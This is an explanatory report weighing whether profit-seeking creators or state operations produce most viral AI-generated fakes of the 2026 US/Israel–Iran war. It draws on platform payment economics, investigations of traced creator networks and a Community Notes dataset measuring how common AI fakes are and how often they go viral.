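# Who Makes Viral AI Fakes of War: Profit-Seeking Creators or States?

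## The question, the terms and the recent wars

AI-generated war fakes are images, videos and sound recordings that people make with artificial intelligence and pass off as records of real fighting. They spread widely after the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. One fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts, and another, of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai on fire, drew tens of millions of views. In the first days of the war, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that the fakes it had examined had drawn hundreds of millions of views in total.

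Two rival accounts of where the fakes come from emerged almost at once. The first is that people make them for money. Nikita Bier, head of product at the social network X, said that "99%" of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to "game monetization", meaning to collect the payments X makes to users whose posts attract attention. In The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*, Bier adds that nearly all of these users had no apparent political motive. Timothy Graham, who studies digital media at the Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that for a creator who qualifies for payment, viral AI content is "basically a money printer".

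The second account points to governments, above all Iran's. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026), a Clemson University report, disclosed at least 62 accounts affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, the elite military force that answers to the supreme leader. *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, by Cyabra, a company that sells software for detecting such campaigns, describes a coordinated pro-Iran effort with 145 million views. *Explosive Media*, by Rapid Response Mechanism Canada, the Canadian government's monitoring unit for foreign disinformation, judges that the makers of one popular series of animated videos likely have ties to a senior Iranian official.

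The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, describes two coordinated networks on X in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) and leaves open whether money or ideology drove them.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bier was talking about accounts on X that post AI war videos. Cyabra counted views on four platforms, and 72 percent of those views came from TikTok. The Clemson researchers studied one network, and the Canadian analysts studied cartoons. All of them could be right, so the terms need some care before anyone combines the evidence.

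### The wars behind the evidence

Most of that evidence comes from four conflicts. Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine began in February 2022, before anyone could make a convincing video from a text prompt. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) lists the older methods used there and in Gaza and Armenia: recycled pictures, fake live streams and clips from computer games. Some people ran fake live streams early in the Ukraine war to raise money as well as to get attention, so the commercial motive is older than the AI tools.

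India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir the month before, and the two countries agreed a ceasefire on 10 May.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and a ceasefire took effect on 24 June. Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, reports in *The First AI War* that its staff expected the usual flood of old images on the first day but found none, because Tehran residents were posting genuine footage of the explosions. The falsehoods that day came from people dismissing real photographs as fake. AI fakes appeared after Iran fired back, when Iran's supporters shared invented scenes of a ruined Tel Aviv and Israel's supporters shared invented scenes of crowds in Tehran cheering for Israel. Israel's foreign minister posted a clip of the gates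 of Tehran's Evin prison blowing apart. The strike on the prison was real, but forensic analysts judged the clip likely to be AI-made.

The fourth conflict is unresolved. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, died on its first day, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel, Gulf states and American bases. By 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify was suggesting that the war might already have produced more viral AI fakes than any other, according to *AI on the frontlines* by EBU Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's verification network. Pakistan brokered a two-week truce on 8 April, the United States extended it, and a 60-day memorandum followed in June. Fighting resumed on 8 July. By 11 July, President Trump was saying the ceasefire was over but had agreed to more talks (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*).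 The memorandum expired on 17 August, and Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026) reported no sign of a settlement.

The United States and Iran still had no deal on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports an American blockade of Iranian ports, new attacks on tankers in the Strait of Hormuz and seven Iranian conditions for reopening the strait. It also reports Trump's argument that the United States needs neither a deal nor a return to military action. Research on the fakes has not kept up with the war. Cyabra's data stop on 23 March and ISD's on 27 March, and RRM Canada reviewed the output of March, so most of their evidence on the fakes' sources comes from a single month.

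### What counts as a fake

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered. The definition includes altered media because many fakes start from something real. Iranian missiles and drones did hit the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain on the first day of the 2026 war, and genuine videos showed it. The next day, a fake satellite image showing extensive damage to the base began to spread, and the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper with links to the Iranian state, shared it. Someone had apparently made the fake from a real satellite image taken a year earlier. BBC Verify detected SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google adds to its tools' output, which showed that a Google AI tool had been used. Watermarks like this, and metadata showing that a file came from an AI tool, are called provenance signals.

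Miscaptioned media are real footage presented with a false time, place or event. In the first days of the war, prominent accounts shared a clip that supposedly showed the aftermath of a drone attack on the American embassy in Riyadh, but the footage was of an earlier car accident in the same city. Miscaptioned clips carry no AI watermark, and AI-detection software will not catch them.

Both are crisis misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims about a war, attack or disaster that spread while it is unfolding, whatever the poster intends. The term also covers false claims that a genuine picture is fake.

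Any count of synthetic war videos includes some judgments about clips that are hard to classify. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a recording of a CCTV screen that appeared to show an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. The strike was real and killed and injured civilians. A rapid-response group at the human rights organisation WITNESS found evidence of generative AI in the clip with some detection tools, but BBC Verify and Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, found no conclusive sign of it.

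Realistic fakes also differ from openly animated propaganda, such as the videos in the Canadian report, which use Lego-style figures to mock Trump. People likewise shared "All Eyes on Rafah", an AI image of a tent camp in Gaza, more than 47 million times in 2024 as a slogan. Such material can mislead through what it implies, but its effect does not depend on viewers taking it for a record of an event. The Canadian finding is therefore evidence about who makes the cartoons, but it does not show who makes the false footage of burning cities.

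Official accounts post both kinds. EBU Spotlight's *'Slopaganda'* collects AI memes from Iranian embassies, including pictures of Trump and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu taking orders from the devil. Iran's embassy in Austria also published a realistic AI image of a blood-spattered schoolbag after a real attack on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 168 people.

### Four kinds of actor

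A profit-seeking creator is a person or group that posts mainly to earn money, whether from platform payments, advertising, scams or the sale of accounts. Platform payments come through creator payment programmes, which pay account holders according to the attention their posts receive. Estimates of what X pays are usually based on verified impressions, the number of times posts are shown to X Premium subscribers.

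A state operation is content made or spread by a government body, or by others under its direction or pay. According to the best available judgments, states on both sides of the Iranian conflict have run such operations. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) examined an AI-assisted campaign to overthrow the Iranian government and concluded that an Israeli government body, or a private subcontractor working closely with one, most likely ran it. Attribution means a finding, with a stated level of confidence, that a particular actor is behind an account or item, so leaving out "most likely" would change the claim.

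An account is state-linked when evidence connects it to a government but does not show that the government directs or pays it. Graphika's *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, on the June 2025 war, similarly describes pro-Iran actors with "varying levels of proven state affiliation". Coordination means signs that several accounts are run together, such as shared text, timing or mutual reposting. It is even weaker evidence of a state role, because a business running twenty accounts would leave the same signs as a ministry doing so.

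These distinctions are easy to lose. RRM Canada cites an estimate by ISD experts that "Iran's broader AI-driven operations" likely drew over a billion views in the war's first month. ISD's published total of a billion covers all posts by the two networks it studied, whether or not they were made with AI, and ISD reported no evidence of state backing beyond reposts and quotes from diplomats and state-media figures. If RRM Canada was referring to that total, the description changed from "pro-Iranian" to "Iran's" as the figure passed from ISD to RRM Canada.

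A partisan volunteer posts in support of one side out of conviction, without pay or direction. The activists who spread the Rafah image are the clearest example. Volunteers are also the hardest group to document, because an investigator can trace a payment or an order but can rarely prove that there was none.

The mixed case combines these motives. Explosive Media, the Tehran outlet behind the Lego-style videos, presents itself as independent and asks its audience for cryptocurrency donations. After first denying any work for the government, its representative told the BBC that the Iranian regime is a "customer". Work that a government buys is a state operation by the definition above, but work that the same people make independently and fund with donations may not be.

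The same video can involve both a profit-seeking creator and a state. Suppose a man with no stake in the war makes a video of a burning warship because X will pay for the views, and an Iranian embassy reposts it. The man is a profit-seeking creator and the originator, the account that first makes or posts an item. The embassy is an amplifier, an account that spreads the item further. Its repost is a state operation because an embassy is a government body, but making the video was not, since no official ordered or paid for it. This report therefore classifies each act of posting rather than the video itself, so the video has two entries.

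Small changes to the story would change the answer. If the embassy had commissioned the video, the whole chain would be a state operation. If instead the man noticed how many views the embassy's reposts bring and started making whatever the embassy likes to share, his motive would still be money and nobody would be directing him, but a government would be shaping what he makes. From outside, this would look much like a commission.

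Two real cases come close. In June 2025 the *Tehran Times* posted a video captioned "Doomsday in Tel Aviv", which Factnameh traced to an Arabic-language TikTok account that regularly produces AI scenes of destruction. Readers added a correction through X's Community Notes, which are written by users and appear under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. The newspaper left the post up. The *Tehran Times* is a state-affiliated newspaper, not an embassy, and Factnameh did not show that the TikTok account earned anything. In March 2026 Iran's embassies in South Africa and Australia shared content from one of the two networks ISD described, but the motive of the people behind that network remains unknown. The embassy accounts themselves can be genuine. EBU Spotlight checked the accounts it studied against a list on the Iranian foreign ministry's website, because anyone can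 buy X's blue badge.

### Four meanings of "main source"

Calling profit-seekers or states the main source of war fakes may mean that they post the most fakes, get the most views, originate the fakes, or do the most harm. These measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical week of posts shows.

Suppose 1,000 posts carry fake war footage. Profit-seeking creators publish 900 of them, at 20,000 views each, and state accounts publish 100, at 300,000 views each. Creators account for 90 percent of the posts, but states get 30 million of the 48 million views, or 62.5 percent. If 60 of the state posts are copies of clips that creators made first, then 960 of the 1,000 posts originated with creators. Crediting views to the originator instead of the poster would raise the creators' share from 18 million views to 36 million, or 75 percent.

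Ranking the sources by harm could produce yet another order. A forged satellite image that misleads a newsroom about a naval base may do more damage than a hundred crude fakes of explosions that viewers scroll past. Mahsa Alimardani, a researcher on Iran, told BBC Verify that fake videos also weaken trust in verified information and make real evidence harder to document. Whoever posts the most fakes is not necessarily responsible for most of that harm.

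The published figures do not all measure the same thing. Bier's 99 percent is a share of accounts, which is closest to a count of items, and the few remaining accounts could still have drawn most of the views. The totals from ISD, Cyabra and RRM Canada are views, but each covers a chosen set of accounts or videos, so none of them gives a share of all fake footage in circulation. First origin is the least documented of the four, because someone has to trace a clip back through its copies, as Factnameh did with the Tel Aviv video.

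### Why the answer matters for policy

In the first week of the 2026 war, X changed its payment rules, as 404 Media reported in *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage*. The News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* gave the penalties as 90 days without revenue sharing for a first offence and permanent exclusion for later ones. The rule assumes that profit-seeking creators are responsible for the fakes. It removes the incentive for people who post them to earn money from X, but not for a government that wants the world to believe it has sunk an American ship, or for a volunteer who would post for nothing. If Bier is right about motives, the rule addresses the main cause of the problem on X. If states are responsible for most of the views or most of the harm, most of the problem will remain, and governments and platforms will have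 to rely on other means, such as exposing and removing networks.

A newspaper or embassy that takes its fakes from commercial creators depends on their output, so cutting creators' pay could also reduce the supply of fakes available to state accounts. The effect would depend on how easily officials could make the videos themselves, and on whether creators were earning enough from war footage for the cut to matter to them.

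## What fake war footage costs to make and what it earns

X does not publish how many accounts it pays or how much they earn, so the evidence on what war footage brings in is limited to platform rules, AI tool prices, outside estimates and the few creators who have talked to reporters.

### From prompt to payout

*The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026), from the British non-profit newsroom the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, shows how little skill it takes to make an AI video about a war. The Bureau interviewed a man in Pakistan who ran Facebook pages full of AI videos, and he sent the reporters a YouTube tutorial of the kind he had learned from. In it, a creator asks Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news, finds a summary of the latest on the US-Iran war and pastes it into CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company. CapCut generates a video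 from the text, and ChatGPT makes the thumbnail.

Making a realistic scene of a missile strike takes a dedicated video generator, which suppliers charge for by the second. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), of the research group AI Forensics, compared prices in late 2025. Google's Veo 3 cost 40 cents a second with sound, or $3.20 for an eight-second clip. A faster, lower-quality version cost $1.20 for the same length, and five seconds from Alibaba's Wan 2.5 cost 40 cents. The researchers also estimated that 10,289 AI videos they had collected from TikTok cost between $8,100 and $25,800 to make, or roughly 80 cents to $2.50 each, and that no account had spent more than $1,237.

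Copying someone else's clip costs nothing, and few of the people behind the 300 or more posts of the fake Tel Aviv video can have paid to generate it. X did not list originality as a condition for pay at the time, but made it one when it replaced the programme in September 2026.

In March 2026, a creator had to qualify for X's payment programme to collect money from it. X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* help page lists the conditions: an active Premium subscription, at least five million organic impressions (views that nobody paid to promote) within three months, at least 500 verified followers and residence in a supported country. X originally required 15 million impressions, according to Nairametrics' *X lowers eligibility for revenue sharing to 5 million impressions* (2023).

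An account can reach five million views in 90 days without a single hit if it posts enough. *Impression Zombies* (Uehara and Murayama, 2026) examines accounts that flood X with copied posts and irrelevant replies to collect views. Among people who replied to 101 very popular Japanese posts in July 2024, the researchers identified 993 such accounts and compared them with 4,504 ordinary users. The zombies averaged 43 posts a day, against 14 for ordinary users, and those less than 500 days old averaged 87. At 87 posts a day, an account needs about 640 views per post to reach five million in 90 days, while at 14 posts a day it needs nearly 4,000. The phrase "follow back" was also far more common in the zombies' profiles, probably because they needed followers to qualify for X's payments. However, the researchers counted the blue Premium badge as one sign of a zombie, so the study is not independent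 evidence that these accounts are after the payments.

X paid creators every two weeks once they had earned at least $30 and the payment company Stripe had checked their identity. As of August 2026, X's list of payout countries included Bangladesh, India, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and Vietnam but not Pakistan, Iran or Russia. A creator in Lahore would therefore have needed a partner or payout account abroad, or another way to make money from an audience.

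### Twenty million views on X

An account qualified for the programme with five million impressions from any viewers, but its pay depended mainly on views by Premium subscribers. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in 2023 that scammers would otherwise "use bots to spam views to infinity".

In comments to BBC Verify, Graham estimated that X could pay $8 to $12 per million verified impressions. At that rate, a fake clip with 20 million views would earn $160 to $240 if every view came from a subscriber.

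No real clip could come near that ceiling, because so few people subscribe. X has 4.4 million Premium subscribers among about 550 million users, or 0.8 percent, according to Social Media Today's report on a stock-market filing by X's parent company, SpaceX. If subscribers accounted for the same share of the clip's 20 million views, only 160,000 views would count and the creator would earn less than $2. The real share should be higher, since subscribers presumably spend more time on X. But even if all 4.4 million saw the clip once, it would earn only $35 to $53. The filing's count may leave out the cheapest tier of Premium, which would raise these figures somewhat. At Graham's rates, an account needs 2.5 million to 3.75 million verified impressions to reach the $30 minimum payout.

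Musk's 2023 description also suggests modest sums. He said that lowering the threshold essentially made Premium free for accounts with more than five million views, which implies that an account just above that level would earn roughly the price of its subscription. Graham's phrase "money printer" is therefore hard to reconcile with his estimate, unless creators run many accounts or have hits all the time.

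One creator reported a very different income. *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles Robby Lefkowitz, who posts provocations about dating under the name Murray Hill Guy. Lefkowitz told Fortune magazine that X typically paid him between $3,000 and $10,000 a month, and a little under $80,000 in all. After one of his posts drew more than 50 million views, his next fortnightly cheque was "in the thousands". These payments were not for war content, but they came from the same programme.

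Some of the gap arises because Graham estimated a price per view, while Lefkowitz described an established account's income from all its posts. The cheque he received after his biggest hit also covered his other posts from the same period, and a hit brings new followers who see those posts too.

That cannot be the whole explanation. At $12 per million, earning $3,000 a month takes 250 million verified impressions, so the average Premium subscriber would have to see Lefkowitz's posts 57 times a month, or 189 times for $10,000. Graham's rate must therefore be too low for at least some accounts. X did not pay a flat rate per view. Under its rules, views in the Home timeline carried weight, views by subscribers to the more expensive Premium+ tier might count for more, and different formats might be weighted differently. An account that subscribers follow closely could earn far more per view than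 a stray clip seen mostly by non-subscribers. Lefkowitz's figures are also self-reported, and Fortune chose him because he had done well.

His figures give a rough upper estimate for the fake clip. If the post with 50 million views brought in $2,000, and pay rose in proportion to views, 20 million views would bring $800. The clip could earn anything from a couple of dollars to $800 or a little more, and the lower half of that range seems more likely for an account without a loyal subscribing audience.

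Most clips never reach 20 million views. Suppose one in 50 goes viral. At 80 cents to $2.50 per clip, a creator spends $40 to $125 for each viral one, which could be more than X would pay for it at Graham's rates. Someone who copies a clip that is already spreading avoids that cost. Pay at these levels gives people a much stronger reason to repost war fakes than to make them, so profit-seeking creators could easily be the main spreaders of these fakes on X without being their main source.

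### TikTok, YouTube and Facebook

TikTok pays far more per view, but for a narrower set of videos. *TikTok vs Reels vs Shorts* (2026), a November guide from the trade site Everything-PR, puts TikTok's rate at $0.40 to $1.00 per thousand qualified views and the rate for Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, at $0.03 to $0.10. These are not the platforms' own figures, but if they are right, 20 million eligible views would earn $8,000 to $20,000 on TikTok and $600 to $2,000 on Shorts, compared with Graham's $160 to $240 on X.

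Most short fakes would earn nothing from TikTok's Creator Rewards Program. An account needs more than 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, and each video must run for at least a minute and get at least 1,000 views. Stanusch and colleagues followed 354 TikTok accounts that post AI-generated material on many subjects, including false news. Only 89 met both account thresholds, 62 of those had posted anything longer than a minute, and 13 percent of all the videos were eligible for pay. Most videos lasted five to eight seconds, the length a generator produces in one go.

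Some creators stretched their videos to get past the one-minute minimum, including one account that ran two renderings of a 35-second story about a cat rescuing children from a hole back to back. A full minute of Veo 3 footage cost $24 at late-2025 prices, and at Everything-PR's rates a TikTok video would earn that back after 24,000 to 60,000 qualified views. TikTok is therefore a much better business than X for anyone willing to make longer videos. A six-second clip of a burning tower on TikTok was probably too short to earn Creator Rewards.

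Facebook's payments are harder to estimate. Everything-PR lists no share of advertising revenue for Reels, the short videos on Meta's platforms, but Meta's content monetisation tool pays some Facebook creators through ad placements and bonuses for posts that do well. The man in Pakistan used it to earn around $1,500 a month from one page. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* reports that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images, which they learned to make from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on the messaging app Telegram.

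These sums are worth more in Pakistan than in New York. Most Pakistani provinces set the monthly minimum wage at 40,000 rupees in 2025, about $140, and the man's page brought in more than ten times that. A single clip that earned $240, the top of Graham's estimate, would bring in well over a month's minimum wage. "Whoever is doing this work is doing it to make an earning," the man told the Bureau, after mentioning the price of petrol. Payments too small to interest creators in rich countries can therefore sustain a supply of fakes.

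### Makers whom investigators have traced

Investigators have found people and networks that make money this way, but only some of the cases concern war. None of the investigations below traced fake footage of a missile strike to its maker.

The largest war-related case is on YouTube. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes channels whose scripts, pictures and narration all show signs of AI. Synthetic voices narrate most of the videos, and five channels use AI-generated newsreaders. At least one channel left a chatbot's remarks in its video descriptions, including suggestions for further edits, so nobody can have read them closely before publishing. Two billion views would earn $60,000 to $200,000 at Everything-PR's rate for Shorts, though longer videos earn at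 different rates and YouTube may not have paid every channel.

Another group of accounts posts fake videos of American soldiers. Tuquero (2026), in the PolitiFact article *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI videos of weeping or freezing service members. Together they had 29.6 million views. In one clip, an AI-generated soldier tells her father that she has to hold the line and asks viewers to tap the plus sign on her profile, which makes them followers. Such videos continued after the spring. Wilkins (2026), in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, describes a Facebook account called "America's Honor" that began posting in July and had more than 113,000 followers by October.

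Many of the accounts PolitiFact examined did not appear to be seeking money, and Facebook said that the pages it removed were not monetised. Such accounts may still be intended to make money later. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, told PolitiFact that they may gather an audience first and then post links to sell anything from clothing to intimate content. A Facebook page called "Brave Marine", with 31,000 followers, already linked to a site with job listings for a maritime company, and the phone number on the site's registration had previously been connected to fraud campaigns.

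Crypto fraud is one form the later stage can take. According to Live Bitcoin News, ZachXBT, an investigator who traces cryptocurrency transactions, exposed a network of more than ten accounts in March 2026. The operators bought accounts that already had followers, posted alarming claims about war and politics several times a day and reposted them from their other accounts. They also used AI to mimic the voices of well-known online figures. Once the audience was large enough, they promoted fake giveaways and tokens whose price they had inflated. ZachXBT put the profits at six figures. One token promotion dates from 22 February, six days before the strikes on Iran began, so the network was exploiting war panic before this war started. Suspending such accounts from creator payments would barely reduce their income, because the money comes from the victims.

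In the remaining cases, creators applied the business model to other subjects. The man in Pakistan is a devout Muslim who ran Britain Today, a page with 192,000 followers that carried videos hostile to Muslims. One video showed an AI version of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Islamic dress insulting Pakistanis. A week after the war began, it reached about 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. He said that his English was poor and that he had not looked at what the videos said, which the Bureau found hard to believe because the pictures made the content obvious. He deleted many of the posts when a reporter challenged him, and Meta removed the accounts. Only the tutorial in this case concerns the war, and it uses news from Iran as raw material like any other.

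Sri Lanka has a larger version of the same trade. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025), a joint investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, identified more than 100 Facebook pages and groups with 1.6 million followers that spread anti-migrant messages to British audiences, "seemingly purely for profit". Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* identifies the man at the centre as Geeth Sooriyapura, who claims to have earned $300,000. He also sells lessons, so he has a reason to exaggerate. Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026) reports that BBC journalists later traced more such pages to Sri Lanka and other countries. One page, "Great British People", claimed to be in Yorkshire. The Bureau's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) found similar videos on TikTok, some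 of which earned their makers money.

404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* goes further and blames this kind of content almost entirely on the platforms' payment programmes. Its evidence includes X's account-location feature, which placed "Ivanka News" in Nigeria, "Native American Soul" in Bangladesh and "Barron Trump News" in Macedonia. These locations suggest a profit motive, since few Bangladeshis have a personal stake in Native American politics, but they don't show that anyone was paid. Interviews and traced payments are much stronger evidence of motive, but only a few cases have either.

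### Signs that separate the motives

Most people who run these accounts will never give an interview, so investigators have to infer their motives from their behaviour. A profit-seeking creator who earns money from views should not care who wins the war, and so should post for whichever side draws a crowd, or for both, change topics when the news changes and stop when the payments stop. A state wants people to believe something specific, so it should keep to one message even when few people are watching, build up accounts before it needs them and continue without payment from the platform. A volunteer cares about the outcome, as a state does, but has no budget or plan, and so reacts to events much as a profit-seeker does.

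| Sign | Profit-seeking creator | State operation | Partisan volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides that one operator serves | Either or both | One | One |
| Subjects before the war | Whatever was popular | The government's concerns | Personal life, the cause |
| Origin of the accounts | Bought, or grown on any trend | Prepared for the purpose | An ordinary personal account |
| Timing of posts | After the news | Sometimes before it | After the news |
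| When platform pay stops | Leaves or changes subject | Continues | Continues |

Posting for both sides is the most telling of these signs, and there is some evidence of it. ThePrint quotes Bier describing the people behind a set of fake war accounts as "just broke people" who were "jumping on any relevant trend". Some of the accounts posed as Iranian and others as an "IDF Girl", a supporter or member of the Israeli military, and Bier says people in Pakistan ran both kinds. A government ministry has no obvious reason to do that unless it wants to inflame the conflict.

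The sign is useful only if the investigator knows which accounts the same person runs. The man in Pakistan ran other accounts that shared verses from the Quran. Each account stuck to one kind of message, so anyone who saw them separately would have taken him for an anti-Muslim campaigner on one and a preacher on another. Platforms can link accounts through logins and payout details, but outsiders usually have to guess from shared text and timing. A profit-seeker with a single account may also support only one side, because followers who came for that side would leave if the account switched.

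An account that predates the war is weak evidence of state involvement, because people seeking profit also had reason to use one. The crypto network bought accounts with ready-made audiences, and X's threshold of five million impressions in three months favoured anyone who had built up an account before the war. An account's earlier posts are more useful evidence. If it covered celebrity gossip and football until 27 February and missiles afterwards, money is the more likely motive, whereas years of posts about American bases in the Gulf point towards a state or a committed volunteer. Some of PolitiFact's soldier accounts date from around the start of the war, as would be expected if their creators were reacting to the news.

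The most direct test of the profit motive is whether people stop making fakes when the pay stops, but the one relevant precedent is discouraging. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compared random samples of 10,000 videos from before and after the 2023 launch of TikTok's Creativity Program, which paid for videos longer than a minute. Creators across the platform made longer videos, but the share about conspiracy theories stayed the same. Payment may well matter more for war fakes, because the study predates cheap AI video, when convincing fakes took far more work, and because conspiracy theories do not surge overnight as a war does. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that everyone who spreads rumours does it for the platform's money.

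The test can also fail in both directions. The crypto scammers would keep posting without platform pay because they earn their money elsewhere, and the soldier pages could do the same while they collect followers. A contractor who makes videos for a government might stop when the contract ends. Explosive Media, which counts the Iranian regime as a customer, could keep posting or stop. When posts fall after a payment rule changes, the news may have changed as well. X's March rule, for instance, came five weeks before a truce, and creators who chase the news would have moved on from the war at that point whether or not X was paying them.

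Advance knowledge of events is much rarer, and harder to explain by profit. Marketing Magazine's *We Spoke To The Man Making Viral Lego-Style AI Videos For Iran* reports that Explosive Media released a video about the ceasefire agreement before any official announcement. A lucky guess or a leak to journalists could explain one such case. Several from the same outlet would be strong evidence that it had a source inside a government, but not that the government had ordered the videos.

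An account that supports one side, earns nothing and posts within hours of each strike could equally belong to a volunteer or to a state operation posing as one. Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the account's behaviour, such as a payment, a leaked instruction or a technical trace to a government office.

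## Counts of fake images and videos by fact-checkers and note writers

Investigators have traced too few operators to show who makes most war fakes. Fact-checkers, and the X users who write Community Notes, check far more posts because they can judge a suspicious post without knowing who runs the account. Their tallies are therefore better evidence of how many fakes there are, how widely they spread and which side they favour.

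### A dataset built from Community Notes

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) present CONVEX, a dataset of more than 150,000 notes on misleading images and videos, each paired with the X post it corrects. They downloaded X's public notes for January 2021 to January 2026 and kept the 1.8 million in which a user had marked a post as misinformed or potentially misleading. They then selected notes containing words such as "photo" or "footage" and fetched the posts. This gave them 66,135 pairs with an image and 86,131 with a video, on all subjects, not only war.

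The researchers sorted the pairs into miscaptioned, AI-generated and edited (digitally altered) posts. They first labeled each pair using a list of keywords ("reused photo", "photoshopped", "synthetic image"). Gemma 3, a Google AI model that can interpret pictures as well as text, then gave each pair a second label based on the post, its media and the note. Where the two labels differed, the researchers ran Gemma again with the keyword label included and used the majority label of the three.

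Miscaptioned posts, which reuse old or unrelated footage, made up 60.2 percent of the image pairs and 75.6 percent of the video pairs, while AI-generated posts made up 16.3 and 12.8 percent. The edited category may include pictures changed with AI tools, so the AI-generated share could be somewhat larger.

The researchers also checked 600 pairs by hand. They agreed with 91 percent of the AI-generated labels for images and 87 percent for videos. If 13 percent of the videos labelled AI-generated were mislabelled, the true AI-generated share of videos falls to about 11 percent. If every wrongly labelled miscaptioned or edited video was really AI-made, the share rises to about 19 percent. The range is wide because there are so many miscaptioned videos that even a small error rate among them can change the share substantially.

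CONVEX counts a post once for each note it received. AI-generated videos averaged 1.61 notes each and miscaptioned videos 1.85, so AI-generated videos probably make up around 15 percent of distinct videos, a little more than their share of post-note pairs. Each note is one user's accusation, and raters reached a verdict on at least one note for 36 percent of the AI-generated video posts and 30 percent of the miscaptioned ones.

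The most serious gap for determining who is responsible is that Chrysidis and colleagues could not retrieve posts that users had deleted or posts from suspended accounts. Networks that X has removed are therefore missing, whether a government or a spam business ran them. The data also stop a month before the first strikes on Iran in 2026.

The researchers' count of AI-generated image pairs rose from 1,524 for 2023 to 3,822 for 2024 and 5,520 for 2025. Notes on AI videos jumped after OpenAI released Sora 2 and Google released Veo 3.1 in late 2025. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24 percent of its fact-checks from January 2025 to March 2026. The same study done a year earlier would have found 8 percent.

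### Which fakes go viral

Chrysidis and colleagues also asked whether AI fakes attract more attention than other misleading posts. They added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and called a post viral if its total was in the top 1 percent for that month among posts of the same kind, image or video. The virality share of a category c in month m is then

V(c, m) = P(c | viral, m) / P(c | m)

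where the numerator is the category's share of that month's viral posts and the denominator is its share of all that month's posts. A value of 1 means that the category goes viral exactly as often as its numbers would predict. The last column of the table multiplies the first two, and is rough because the virality shares are averages over many months.

| Category | Share of pairs | Average virality share | Rough share of viral posts |
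|---|---|---|---|
| Images, miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 55% |
| Images, edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 24% |
| Images, AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 25% |
| Videos, miscaptioned | 75.6% | 0.97 | 73% |
| Videos, edited | 9.3% | 1.13 | 11% |
| Videos, AI-generated | 12.8% | 1.25 | 16% |

AI fakes are overrepresented among viral posts, but miscaptioned posts still outnumber them by more than two to one for images and more than four to one for videos.

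These ratios are based on small numbers of viral posts. The monthly analysis starts in May 2023 for images and September 2023 for videos, so an average month has about 2,000 image pairs and 3,000 video pairs, of which 20 to 30 count as viral. A virality share of 1.25 means about five viral AI videos a month where four would be proportionate. The excess appears in most months, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but selection could account for some of it. If note writers tend to overlook AI fakes that few people see, CONVEX is missing many of them and the virality share is too high.

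Since 1 percent of posts are viral by definition, the formula gives an AI video about a 1.25 percent chance of going viral and a miscaptioned one about 0.97 percent. A creator can thus expect about 0.3 more viral posts from 100 AI videos than from 100 old clips. At the prices that Stanusch and colleagues estimated, that small edge would cost $80 to $250, which may be one reason why recycled footage remains so common. AI has the advantage when no suitable old clip exists, as with a video of a particular American aircraft carrier sinking.

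Likes made up a larger share of the response to AI posts than to miscaptioned ones, which drew proportionally more reposts and replies. A like takes little effort and does not show that the person believed the picture, so the virality figures measure attention and are weak evidence of whether people were deceived.

### Counts from the 2026 war

New York Times reporters Stuart Thompson and Alexander Cardia identified more than 110 distinct AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks of the war with Iran (*Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, 2026). These showed screaming Israelis under fire in Tel Aviv, Iranians mourning their dead and missiles hitting American warships. The newspaper put their combined audience only in the millions, plus an unknown number of people in private messaging apps. The BBC's fact-checkers found hundreds of millions of views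 but did not count distinct fakes, so the two sets of figures cannot be combined into an average audience per fake.

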